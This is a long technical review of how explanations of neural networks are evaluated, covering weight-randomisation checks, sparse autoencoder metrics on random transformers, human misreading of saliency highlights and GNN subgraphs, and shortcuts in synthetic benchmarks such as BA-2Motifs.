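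Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation results with those of a test that blurs the image patches an explanation scores highest and measures how far the class score falls. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients. This almost reverses the randomisation test's ranking. The blurring test doesn't show which ranking is right because, as they acknowledge, a partly blurred image is unlike the images the network learned from.

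The point about partial randomisation is convincing for the early stages of the weight test. It is less convincing for the last stage, when no learned weights were left and the maps from guided backpropagation had still not changed.

### What a pass or a fail establishes

Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight test should be used only to check whether randomisation affects the explanation, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right. A failure counts against an explainer, provided the randomisation changed the model's behaviour and a correct explanation would have changed with it. Yona and Greenfeld's tasks are a way to meet the second condition.

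Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. An explainer could mark words at random, using the classifier's weights to seed the random number generator. Any change to the weights would change the marks, so the explainer would pass both tests, even though its marks have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its prediction. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021), which extended the check to graphs, calls it necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

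Researchers still use the tests, with better controls. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) applied the weight test to a GNN that forecasts the weather. They randomised all its weights at once, five times, then compared the trained model's explanation with those of the random models, and the random models' explanations with each other. The second comparison is useful because two networks of the same design may produce similar explanations for reasons unrelated to training, such as this model's skip connection, which copies a variable's most recent value straight to the forecast.

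For integrated gradients, the random models' explanations resembled each other more than they resembled the trained model's. This held for a forecast during Hurricane Laura, for 50 forecasts chosen at random and for the 50 with the largest errors. Gradient × input did about equally well. Lucatelli and colleagues note that the earlier literature had rated integrated gradients poorly. The difference may be partly because their comparison used signed scores, and because a weather map has no blank background to force an outline into the attribution. The result supports using integrated gradients on this model, but a developer with a different GNN would have to run the test again.

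### Language models with random weights

The same problem has appeared in language models with a different kind of explanation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild the numbers inside a model from a few entries in a large dictionary of "features". Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. Although an SAE doesn't explain a single prediction, people judge its features much as they judge explanations that do, by looking at passages with the words that activate a feature marked and trying to say what those words have in common. There are far too many features to read by hand, so a language model usually writes the descriptions, which are then scored.

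Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. To score a feature, they gave a language model the feature's description and some text with words marked, and asked which marks were right for that feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models.

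A control helps to explain why. Heap and colleagues fed the trained model new random numbers for every word, so that a repeated word got different numbers each time, and the scores fell almost to chance. Random weights, by contrast, preserve a word's identity much as they preserved the bird's outline. The word still produces consistent numbers, and an SAE can find a feature that responds to that word alone. "Responds to the word 'fresh'" is then correct and easy to verify, but the network didn't have to learn anything for it to be true.

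Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores did not reflect when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, while features in the random models tended to stay tied to one or a few words.

The paper first appeared as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and its later title makes a narrower claim. It does not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, and it cites a 2024 study of models trained on chess games in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted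 the results but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them. Their view is compatible with the paper, which criticizes the scores.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later applied random baselines to the SAE itself, leaving the language model intact and restricting what the SAE could learn. Their best baseline scored nearly as high as a fully trained SAE on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of whether single features track known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). On a test of editing facts in the model, it scored 0.73 against the trained SAE's 0.72.

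These figures are less damning than they look. In the baseline that came closest, each feature's direction started at random but could turn by up to about 37 degrees during training, which left plenty of room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the share of variance the SAE reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58. When they froze the other half of the SAE instead, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. The comparison still shows that a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs.

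*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked whether scores improve as an SAE trains. On two measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests, scores got worse with training at some settings, so a developer who relied on them would have preferred the less trained SAE. Both measures switch off selected features and record the effect on simple classifiers, and Chanin recommends dropping them. The most reliable measure was a version of the known-concepts test that uses 113 data sets instead of five, though it still had limited ability to separate similar SAEs.

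*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats all these cases as one statistical problem. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant activity because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper runs a similar test on a BERT model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations could still predict the sentences' sentiment to some extent, although the model had learned nothing about it.

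The paper proposes that researchers repeat the analysis behind every finding on a randomised network and report how much larger the effect is in the trained one. Depending on the claim, they could also compare against a partly trained network or one with only some layers reset. But the paper calls this a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well.

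## How people misread highlighted text and subgraphs

Even if an explainer passes the randomisation tests and its scores are exactly right, a grader can misread them in two ways. The grader may misperceive the highlight, for instance by seeing a long word as more important than a short word with the same score. The grader may also infer a reason that the highlight doesn't give. A highlight on "nothing fresh" shows only that these words mattered to the classifier. A grader might conclude that the classifier understood the negation, but a classifier that was merely trained on many bad reviews containing the phrase could produce the same highlight.

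Better graphics can reduce misperception. They can't stop people from filling in reasons, so researchers have to design their studies to detect it.

### Colour, word length and sentiment

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) reports the most thorough perception experiment, which used random importance scores and no model. The researchers took 150 short sentences from online reviews and presented them as the input to a sentiment classifier. They coloured each word a shade of red, with deeper red for greater importance. Each of 50 crowdworkers saw all 150 sentences, in a random order and with a fresh set of scores. For one word in each sentence, they rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought it was to the model, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

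Random scores let the experiment separate the influence of a word's colour from the influence of the word itself. A real explainer often gives high scores to long or emotional words, so a high rating for "terrible" could come from either influence. With random scores, "terrible" is pale as often as it is deep red.

Schuff and colleagues separated them with a statistical model that treats each rating as a sum of curves, one for each possible influence. In simplified form,

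$$r = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + u_{\text{person}} + u_{\text{sentence}}$$

where $r$ is the perceived importance behind the rating, and the $u$ terms allow for people who give high ratings to everything and for sentences that attract them. If people read only the colour, every curve except the first would be flat.

Colour had by far the largest effect on people's ratings of how important each word was, so they did mostly read the highlights. But other factors also affected the ratings. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. They were lower in longer sentences and rose gradually during the session. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than nearly neutral ones with the same colour. The same shade also looked less important if other words in the sentence were redder.

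Schuff and colleagues then ran two more studies. In one, 25 German speakers rated words in German sentences. The scores were again random, but were supposedly for a fact-checking model. In the other, 60 new participants rated English reviews coloured with real scores from integrated gradients. The table lists the influences other than colour that were statistically significant in each study.

| Influence on the rating | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
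|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Point in the session | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes |

Only word length mattered in all three. Sentiment had an effect in only one, and position in the sentence mattered only in German, so neither effect is safe to generalise.

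The participants' comments help to explain the sentiment effect. One participant, asked to rate a full stop coloured red, gave it a 3, unsure why a full stop would matter, "even though the AI coded it as red color". The participant saw the colour correctly but overruled it. If the classifier did rely on the full stop, as in the earlier example, the participant would have dismissed a correct explanation.

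The participant's answer may have been reasonable, though. The question was how important the word was to the model, and someone who doubts the explainer could sensibly give its colours less weight. Schuff and colleagues interpret the sentiment effect as substitution, in which people answer the easier question of what would matter to them. The ratings alone don't show whether people were doing this or reasonably doubting the explainer. Either way, such ratings partly measure what people already thought.

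### The influence of neighbouring words

In a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked whether the colour of one word affects how people see the next. They used 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking model, and analysed ratings from 100 people. The saliency scores were random for 64 of them and came from SHAP, an explainer that divides the credit for a prediction among the words, for the other 36.

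The effect of a neighbouring word's colour depended on whether the two words belonged together. In "New York", a deep red "New" could make a moderately coloured "York" look more important. When the words were unrelated, a deep red neighbour made the word look less important by contrast. The increase in apparent importance came from the word on the left with random scores, but from the word on the right with SHAP scores. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because SHAP scores for nearby words depend on each other.

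They also reproduced the effects of word length, point in the session, capital letters and grammatical role with both kinds of score. This is useful because the texts, the supposed task and the explainer had all changed. They present the neighbour effects only as proof that such effects exist in one common setting, and don't claim that they generalise to other languages or displays.

When an explainer scores words separately, the developer intends each colour to stand for one number, but people read it together with the colours around it. More accurate scores won't solve this problem.

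### Bar charts and corrected colours

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. The first replaced the coloured background with a bar above each word. All bars have the same width, so long words no longer get more ink, and the top and bottom of each bar's frame give the reader fixed points for comparison. The second corrected the colours. The statistical model from the first study can predict how important each word will look, so a program can make the colour paler where a word is predicted to be overrated and deeper where it is predicted to be underrated. The program repeats this in small steps across the sentence until the predicted distortion shrinks.

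In the study with integrated gradients, each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars, for 9,000 ratings in all. With bars, the effect of word length disappeared, although the words were just as long. This suggests that people had rated longer words higher because of their larger coloured area, and not because longer words usually carry more meaning.

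The corrected colours removed the upward drift over the session, but they replaced the old effect of word length with a different, equally strong one. Neither the corrected colours nor the bars removed most of the other effects. Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars' fixed reference points to stop people from judging words relative to each other, but this did not happen. They suggest that effects of belief, such as the effect of sentiment, vary more between people and would need a correction fitted to each reader.

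Bars are a better choice than a corrected display because they are simple and show the scores unchanged. A corrected display can give two words with the same score different colours.

### When people answer from their own beliefs

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether the argument is valid. For example, if all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. The same argument about cats is equally valid, but people reject the one about birds more often.

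González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, argue that belief bias can spoil studies of explainers. In a common design, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. A good model's output is usually the right answer, so people can do well by working out the right answer themselves. A high score is then weak evidence that the explanation helped.

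As controls, González and colleagues used models of varying quality and added misleading inputs. The models answered questions by picking out words from a Wikipedia passage. The good model was a version of BERT trained for the task, and the medium one was a smaller version that scored about 20 points lower. They trained the poor model to find the last word of the question and return the first place where it occurs in the passage. Asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, it would answer "recorded", while a person would look for a date. The misleading inputs were passages with an added sentence that causes models, but not people, to answer wrongly.

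In the first experiment, 123 crowdworkers predicted the answers of either the good or the poor model. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the ten words that either the plain gradient or integrated gradients scored highest. After each prediction they saw the model's real answer, so they could learn how it behaved. González and colleagues discarded each person's first 15 answers as practice. In the second experiment, 48 people saw explanations from two models side by side and chose the model likely to perform better. The table gives the share of successful answers.

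| Task | No explanation | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the good model | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Predict the good model, misleading passages | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Predict the poor model | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Predict the poor model, misleading passages | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Choose the good model over the poor one | – | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Choose the good model over the medium one | – | 0.85 | 0.52 |

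The usual design would include only the first row, or the first and fifth, and integrated gradients would rank first. With the poor model, the order reverses, and González and colleagues report that the gap of 0.11 is statistically significant. The reversal is even clearer in the last row, where people who saw integrated gradients did little better than a coin toss.

Without explanations, people trying to predict the poor model's answers were biased towards the correct answer. They gave the model's answer only 16 per cent of the time and the correct answer 48 per cent of the time, even though they repeatedly saw the model answer something else. Both kinds of explanation helped a great deal, so people don't simply ignore highlights.

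The plain gradient is not necessarily the more faithful method. When participants compared the good and medium models and said why the worse one would fail, about half of the comments on integrated gradients complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15 per cent for the plain gradient. But words that look irrelevant to a crowdworker may still be the ones the model used, and González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients was more faithful and would have served an engineer better. Their controls do show that which method did better depended on the models they had chosen to explain.

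They also suggest simpler precautions. Crowdworkers earn more by working fast, and time pressure makes people rely more on what they already believe, so researchers could pay for accuracy instead. Researchers could also remove ambiguous questions, or use invented worlds about which nobody has prior beliefs. Invented worlds would be hard to use for tasks involving film reviews, because people already have beliefs about words like "terrible".

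### One neuron with three apparent meanings

People also fill in reasons when they interpret part of a model. Researchers usually interpret a neuron, like a sparse autoencoder feature, from the sentences that activate it most strongly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. In a set of Quora questions, the neuron's top sentences were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others, so it looked like a neuron for song titles.

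They then ran the same model on sentences from Wikipedia. The top sentences began with dates and reported events, such as an incident in the Battle of Britain. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who had looked at only one of these data sets would have had a convincing account of the neuron, but the account would have been different for each data set.

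Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences from four data sets. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all the neurons), or sentences picked at random. Two annotators examined each set without knowing which kind it was. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons and 27 of the 33 for random directions, but in only 4 of the 29 sets of randomly picked sentences. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four data sets.

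The patterns were therefore mostly real, since the sentences did resemble each other, but the neuron did not represent what they had in common. BERT gives similar sentences similar embeddings, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. This is why random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Each data set also occupies its own region of the embedding space, so a different group of similar sentences ranks highest in each one.

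Annotators also imagined patterns. At least one of the two annotators found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. Some reported patterns more readily than others: one reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another reported 23 patterns in 40 sets. A study that relies on a single annotator who readily sees patterns could therefore find them in many random sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some patterns in BERT that held across data sets. For about 2 per cent of the word-neuron pairs they checked, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four data sets as the neuron's activity rose. They advise testing an interpretation on several data sets before believing it, and the same advice applies to highlights on single predictions. If a developer has seen "nothing fresh" marked in one review and thinks that the classifier handles negation, they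 could quickly test this with a few reviews containing "nothing stale" or "nothing to dislike".

### Asking people which subgraph is better

Studies of graphs have mostly asked people which explanation they prefer. *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering* (Tilli and Vu, 2024) uses a self-explaining model that answers questions about photographs. The model's input is a graph with the objects in the photograph as nodes and the relations between them as edges, so a man holding a racket becomes two nodes and an edge. Tilli and Vu wanted to compare three methods, AIMLE, SIMPLE and IMLE, for training the model to select nodes.

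Sixty people each compared 18 pairs of explanations, for a total of 1,080 comparisons. They saw the photograph, the question, the model's answer and the correct answer, along with two copies of the graph with the selected nodes in green. Participants were asked to consider the question and answer and decide which green nodes formed "a more valid explanation". Both explanations in a pair had the same number of nodes, so participants couldn't choose one just because it was smaller.

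About 44 per cent of the comparisons ended in a tie. Among the rest, AIMLE did best, with 226 wins and 155 losses. This is reasonable evidence that people found the nodes it selected more relevant. If the question is what the man is holding, for example, they would presumably prefer "man" and "racket" to "man" and "tree".

The participants could not judge whether the model had used the green nodes, because they saw only one answer for each question and not how it changed when the nodes changed. In this design, the part of the model that predicts the answer receives only the selected nodes, whichever training method is used, so people's preferences couldn't show that one method showed this input more accurately than another.

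The paper's figures suggest that what is useful to the model can differ widely from what people find relevant. In one run with SIMPLE, the model answered 90 per cent of the questions correctly, yet the word for the answer appeared in only 49 per cent of its subgraphs. Graders would probably have disliked many of those subgraphs.

Tilli and Vu also report that people ranked the three methods in the same order as two automatic scores, which count how often words from the answer and the question appear among the selected nodes. But with only three methods, a random ranking would match perfectly one time in six. The scores also measure relevance to the question, so even a reliable match would only confirm that they predict plausibility.

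*Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used people's preferences to check a measure of faithfulness. Seventy volunteers looked at film reviews drawn as graphs of words, with the more important parts in darker colours. They saw each review's sentiment and chose the best explanation of why the review was positive or negative. For a review that called something "more of an ordeal than an amusement", the instructions suggested that the best choice would highlight "ordeal".

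Wu and colleagues used the volunteers' ranking of six explainers as the reference for a new score meant to reflect what the classifier relied on, although the volunteers had answered a question about the review rather than the classifier. If the classifier had relied on full stops, the reference would have favoured explainers that failed to show it. The new score agreed with the volunteers slightly better than the usual score did (a rank correlation of 0.71 against 0.66), but swapping two neighbouring explainers in a ranking of six can make that much difference. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the reviews have no ground-truth explanations, and they use other kinds of reference for their two other data sets.

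Some studies compare formats instead of explainers. In *GnnXemplar* (2025), 60 participants saw the same explanation as text and as a subgraph, and preferred the text in 200 of 300 comparisons. The preference was not significant for the one question with a deliberately small and simple subgraph, which suggests that people were avoiding clutter. Because the content was the same, the preference can't reflect a difference in faithfulness. In *GraphXAIN* (2024), 20 researchers and practitioners compared GNNExplainer's subgraphs with written narratives on qualities such as trust, satisfaction and convincingness.

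There is much less evidence on graphs than on text. None of the graph studies assigns scores to nodes at random to test what else affects a reader, or includes a deliberately poor model to test whether people are answering from their own beliefs. People may misperceive graphs too, because the drawing software determines which nodes are in the centre and which edges are long, and a long coloured edge has more ink than a short one. But this is a guess based on the results for text, and the effects of word length and sentiment can't be cited as findings about molecules.

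### Familiar chemistry and tidy shapes

Researchers who propose explainers for graphs often judge pictures of explanations by whether they match known chemistry and whether they are connected and compact. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) use both criteria in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*. Their explainer, SubgraphX, considers only connected subgraphs below a size limit, because they regard scattered nodes as hard to understand. On MUTAG, they praise it for precisely identifying carbon rings and note that the rival explainers GNNExplainer and PGExplainer return separate edges. They conclude that SubgraphX's explanations are more "human-intelligible".

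A connected subgraph from SubgraphX isn't evidence that the explanation is right, because the method searches only connected subgraphs and would return one even for a GNN with random weights. If a GNN relied on two groups at opposite ends of a molecule, a correct explanation would have to be disconnected, and SubgraphX could show both groups only by including the atoms between them. A ring in the highlighted subgraph is also weak evidence, since every compound in this version of MUTAG contains some kind of ring.

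Yuan and colleagues repeat their survey's warning against judging explanations by eye, and add a numerical test that removes the highlighted subgraph and measures how much the prediction changes. Their method, SubgraphX, beat its rivals in five of the six experiments, which is evidence for the method that the pictures can't provide.

People like compact pictures. In *Path-based summary explanations for graph recommenders (extended version)* (2024), 30 students compared recommendations explained by a set of separate paths through a graph with recommendations explained by one subgraph that summarised those paths. They chose the summary about 79 per cent of the time. A summary can be a good way to present an explanation, but this preference gives an advantage to any explainer that leaves things out.

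*Towards Automated Evaluation of Explanations in Graph Neural Networks* (2021) warns that graders who know the domain or the data well can overlook gaps in an explanation. For example, a toxicologist shown a nitrogen atom and only one of its two oxygens might see a nitro group and mentally add the other oxygen. The warning is based on experience with real applications, not an experiment, so how often this happens is unknown. If it is common, expertise makes graders worse at noticing when an explanation is incomplete.

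### Why the smallest subgraph can have zero faithfulness

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) shows that the smallest part of a graph that still leads the model to the same answer can score zero for faithfulness. Such a subgraph seems a natural choice of explanation because it is compact and contains nothing superfluous.

Their measure combines sufficiency and necessity. Let $a$ be the share of changes to the unmarked part that alter the predicted label, and $b$ the share of changes to the marked part that alter it. Then

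$$\text{Suf} = e^{-a}, \qquad \text{Nec} = 1 - e^{-b}, \qquad \text{Faith} = \frac{2 \times \text{Suf} \times \text{Nec}}{\text{Suf} + \text{Nec}}$$

Faithfulness is high only if changing the unmarked part has little effect on the model's output (sufficiency) and changing the marked part has a large effect (necessity). If either sufficiency or necessity is zero, faithfulness is also zero.

If a classifier answers "yes" to any graph with at least one edge, the smallest explanation for its answer on a triangle is one of the three edges. With that edge in place, no change to the other two can alter the answer, so $a = 0$ and sufficiency is 1. But deleting the marked edge leaves the other two, and the answer is still "yes", so $b = 0$ and necessity and faithfulness are both 0.

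The marked edge is enough for the answer, so the score doesn't mean that it is a false reason. But either of the other edges would have done equally well, and a reader can't tell this from the picture. To get any necessity for this classifier, an explainer has to mark all three edges. In a graph with 500 edges it would have to mark all 500, and a grader would probably reject the result as no explanation. Here the preference for compact pictures conflicts with this definition of faithfulness.

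A grader who sees only the smallest subgraph may also be unable to tell which rule the model follows. Suppose a second classifier outputs "yes" only if every node has an edge. It also outputs "yes" for the triangle, and the smallest subgraph that gets the same output is again a single edge with its two end nodes. The two classifiers therefore have identical explanations for the triangle, even though their outputs differ for any graph that has both an edge and an isolated node.

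The explanation can be even stranger when the answer is "no". Suppose the second classifier receives three nodes, two of them joined and the third on its own. It outputs "no" because of the third node, so a person would expect that node to be marked. But any of the three nodes, taken by itself, has no edge and so also gets a "no". An explainer that looks for the smallest subgraph with the same output may therefore mark one of the joined nodes, which did not cause the original "no".

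These examples matter because many self-explaining GNNs aim for such subgraphs. Azzolin and colleagues prove that several common training objectives reach their optimum exactly when the model returns the smallest subgraph that preserves its answer. The proof assumes a model that is always right and that either keeps or discards each edge completely, so the result will hold only approximately for real models.

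They also identify tasks for which the smallest subgraph is a good target. If the label depends only on whether some pattern is present, the smallest subgraph that gives a positive answer contains the pattern, and adding back other parts of the graph can't change that answer. Much of the chemistry in this field fits that description, at least roughly. But the triangle fits it too, with a single edge as the pattern, and the edge's necessity is still zero because the pattern occurs more than once. Suppose a GNN classifies a molecule as mutagenic if it has any nitro group, and this molecule has two. An explainer that marks one of them has found a sufficient reason, and a toxicologist would approve. But a chemist would be wrong to conclude that removing the marked group would change the GNN's prediction, because the other group would remain.

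## What benchmarks with a known answer can and cannot establish

If researchers know the right explanation in advance, they can score an explainer against it without asking a grader. To get such a reference answer, they can plant a pattern in artificial data so that it determines the label, ask people to mark the evidence in real data, or build a model whose workings they already know.

For film reviews, a planted answer might be a made-up word inserted into every negative review. An annotated answer might be the phrase "nothing fresh", marked by a reader. A built-in answer would be the rule in a program written to return "negative" whenever "nothing" and "fresh" both occur. Only the built-in answer describes how a model works. The planted word is a property of the data and the marked phrase is a reader's judgement, so each is the right explanation only if the model uses it.

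### Evidence marked by readers

The best-known annotated benchmark is ERASER, by DeYoung and colleagues, which provides human rationales for several language tasks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, reports that explainers with good scores on tests of the model often fail to find the words people marked in ERASER. This gap would be expected if the models use different evidence from people, though the paper calls it "striking".

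An ERASER score measures plausibility, because the annotators read the text and never examined the model.

The same problem affects graphs. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explainers, notes that it is not always clear whether the model used the collected ground truth. *Zorro* (2021), which proposes an explainer, compares collecting true explanations to "asking the trained model what it was thinking about".

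### Houses and rings

Planted patterns are the usual alternative for graphs. Ying and colleagues introduced BA-Shapes, a data set consisting of one large graph, to test GNNExplainer. They connected 300 nodes by the Barabási–Albert (BA) method, which adds nodes one at a time and favours links to nodes that already have many. They then attached 80 "houses" at random places and added some random edges as noise. Each house has five nodes and six edges, forming a square with a triangle on top. The GNN's task is to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside the houses. An explanation of why the GNN labelled a node "top" should mark the house that contains the node.

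BA-2Motifs, from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), consists of many small BA graphs, half with a house attached and half with a ring of five nodes attached. The GNN has to tell the two kinds apart. In the version used by *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), all nodes have the same ten input numbers, so the GNN can only use the connections to predict the label.

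One way to score an explainer is the overlap measure described earlier. If an explainer marks six edges and four of them belong to the house, the explanation and the house share four of the eight distinct edges they cover, so the score is 4/8, or 0.5. Where several answers are acceptable, *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) uses the one that best matches the explanation.

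Measuring overlap requires a cut-off between marked and unmarked edges. The AUROC is a common score that avoids this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the pattern ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

### From a high score to a trustworthy explainer

To get from a high score to trust in an explainer, one needs a chain of inferences:

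1. The planted pattern determines the label.
2. The model predicts the label accurately.
3. So the model uses the pattern.
4. So an explainer that marks the pattern is correct.
5. So the explainer will also be correct on real data.

Researchers often rely on this chain without stating it. For example, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, planted signals in artificial gene networks. Because their GNN classified the networks perfectly, they attributed all differences between explainers' scores to the explainers. That follows only if perfect accuracy means the GNN used the planted signal.

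*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) is the standard critique of these benchmarks. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises the pitfalls it found. The GNN may be inaccurate, ignore one class's pattern, or need only part of a pattern. The pattern may also be so easy to find that an explainer can succeed without the GNN.

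When a model is inaccurate, the benchmark's known answer may not match what the model uses. If a GNN is right only 70 per cent of the time, it hasn't fully learned the pattern, and an explainer that marks something else may be correct. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, call this uncertainty over whether the model or the explainer is at fault the "blame problem". Researchers can reduce it by reporting the model's accuracy and scoring only explanations of correct predictions, but some uncertainty remains because even a model that is always right may not be using the pattern.

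### Telling houses from rings by counting edges

BA-2Motifs is flawed because a GNN could classify every graph correctly by counting edges. Each graph has 25 nodes and contains either a house, which has six edges, or a ring, which has five. The rest of the graph has 20 edges in both cases, so a graph with a house has 26 edges and a graph with a ring has 25.

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained three kinds of graph network on this task, and all three were perfectly accurate. They then scored explanations against two references. One was the planted pattern. The other was the set of well-connected nodes, which raise the average number of edges per node and would matter to a network that was counting. The AUROC scores for integrated gradients were:

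| Network | Against the planted pattern | Against the well-connected nodes |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| GraphConv | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| GESN | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Someone who judged the explanations only against the planted pattern would conclude that integrated gradients explains GIN perfectly and GESN less well. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude instead that GESN was counting edges and that the explanation was right. Their reasoning is somewhat circular, since they infer what each network learned from the explanations that the benchmark is meant to test.

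Their follow-up, *Relating explanations with the inductive biases of Deep Graph Networks* (2024), provides evidence that avoids this circular reasoning. They varied the number of layers and kept only networks with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Some of these had a single layer, so each node received messages only from its immediate neighbours. Since all nodes start with the same numbers, these messages show only how many neighbours a node has. A one-layer network therefore can't recognise a house, however accurate it is.

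With one layer, GIN's explanations scored 0.78 against the planted pattern and 1.00 against the well-connected nodes. With five layers, they scored 0.96 against the pattern and 0.61 against the nodes. The right reference therefore seems to depend on the network's design as well as the data. Fontanesi and colleagues found the same shortcut in two of the three other data sets they examined.

Researchers can remove a shortcut once they know about it. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* includes a version of BA-2Motifs with a third class, made by deleting one edge from the house or ring. A graph containing a house with a missing edge has 25 edges, the same number as one with an intact ring, so the edge count alone no longer determines the label. This version was designed to test how models handle incomplete patterns. It incidentally blocks the edge-count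 shortcut, though other shortcuts may remain.

### Correct explanations that score badly

Even a GNN that recognises houses may not recognise rings. With only two classes, it can look for a house and answer "ring" if it doesn't find one. Suppose its probability for "house" is

$$P(\text{house}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6h - 3)}}$$

where $h$ is 1 if it detects a house and 0 otherwise. With a house in the graph, the probability is about 0.95. Without one, it is about 0.05, so the GNN answers "ring" with 95 per cent confidence. If someone deletes the ring, $h$ is still 0 and the GNN still answers "ring" with the same confidence. The ring explains nothing about the prediction.

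A correct explainer would give every edge in the ring graph the same score, because no edge matters more than another. The benchmark's known answer is the ring, so the explainer's AUROC is only 0.5. Even if it marks every house perfectly, its average over both classes is 0.75. An explainer that ignores the GNN and marks any loops it finds would score 1. The GNN trained on MUTAG seemed to predict "non-mutagenic" by default, which suggests this can happen outside artificial data too.

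A GNN may also need only part of a pattern. In BA-2Motifs, the graph around the house or ring contains no loops, so a triangle can occur only in a house. A GNN that detects triangles would therefore classify every graph correctly. The correct explanation for its prediction of a house would be the triangle's three edges, but their overlap with the house's six edges is only 0.5. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) also found common pitfalls in three areas, including the generation of synthetic data.

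### Worthless explainers that score well

Suppose the GNN does use the whole house. An explainer that marks the house is then correct, but it might have marked it without examining the GNN. In BA-Shapes, every other node in a house is within two steps of the node being explained, so marking the nearest nodes will often cover much of the house.

Another simple method is PageRank, which scores nodes by how often a random walk along the edges would visit them. Chaszczewicz reports that Amara and colleagues found in 2022 that simple baselines such as PageRank almost always beat more sophisticated explainers on the original synthetic data sets. PageRank uses only the graph, so it would return the same answer for a GNN with random weights and fail the randomisation tests. A benchmark therefore needs such baselines as well as random highlighting. If an explainer can't beat PageRank, its score isn't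 evidence that it has learned anything from the model.

### Harder synthetic graphs

Faber and colleagues responded to these pitfalls with three new synthetic benchmarks. Chaszczewicz reports that none of the explainers they tested did well on all three.

Agarwal and colleagues extended the idea with ShapeGGen, a generator of synthetic graphs in their GraphXAI library. It joins many small graphs, each built around a copy of a pattern such as a house. In the standard version, the GNN predicts whether each node has one or two houses in its immediate neighbourhood. The graph has more than 10,000 nodes, and users can change the size of the pattern, the number of useful node features and other properties.

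In a comparison of eight explainers, none did well on every measure. SubgraphX was the most accurate on average, scoring about 146 per cent higher than the other methods. Explainers did worse when the planted pattern was a house than when it was a triangle, so results on small patterns may overstate an explainer's performance.

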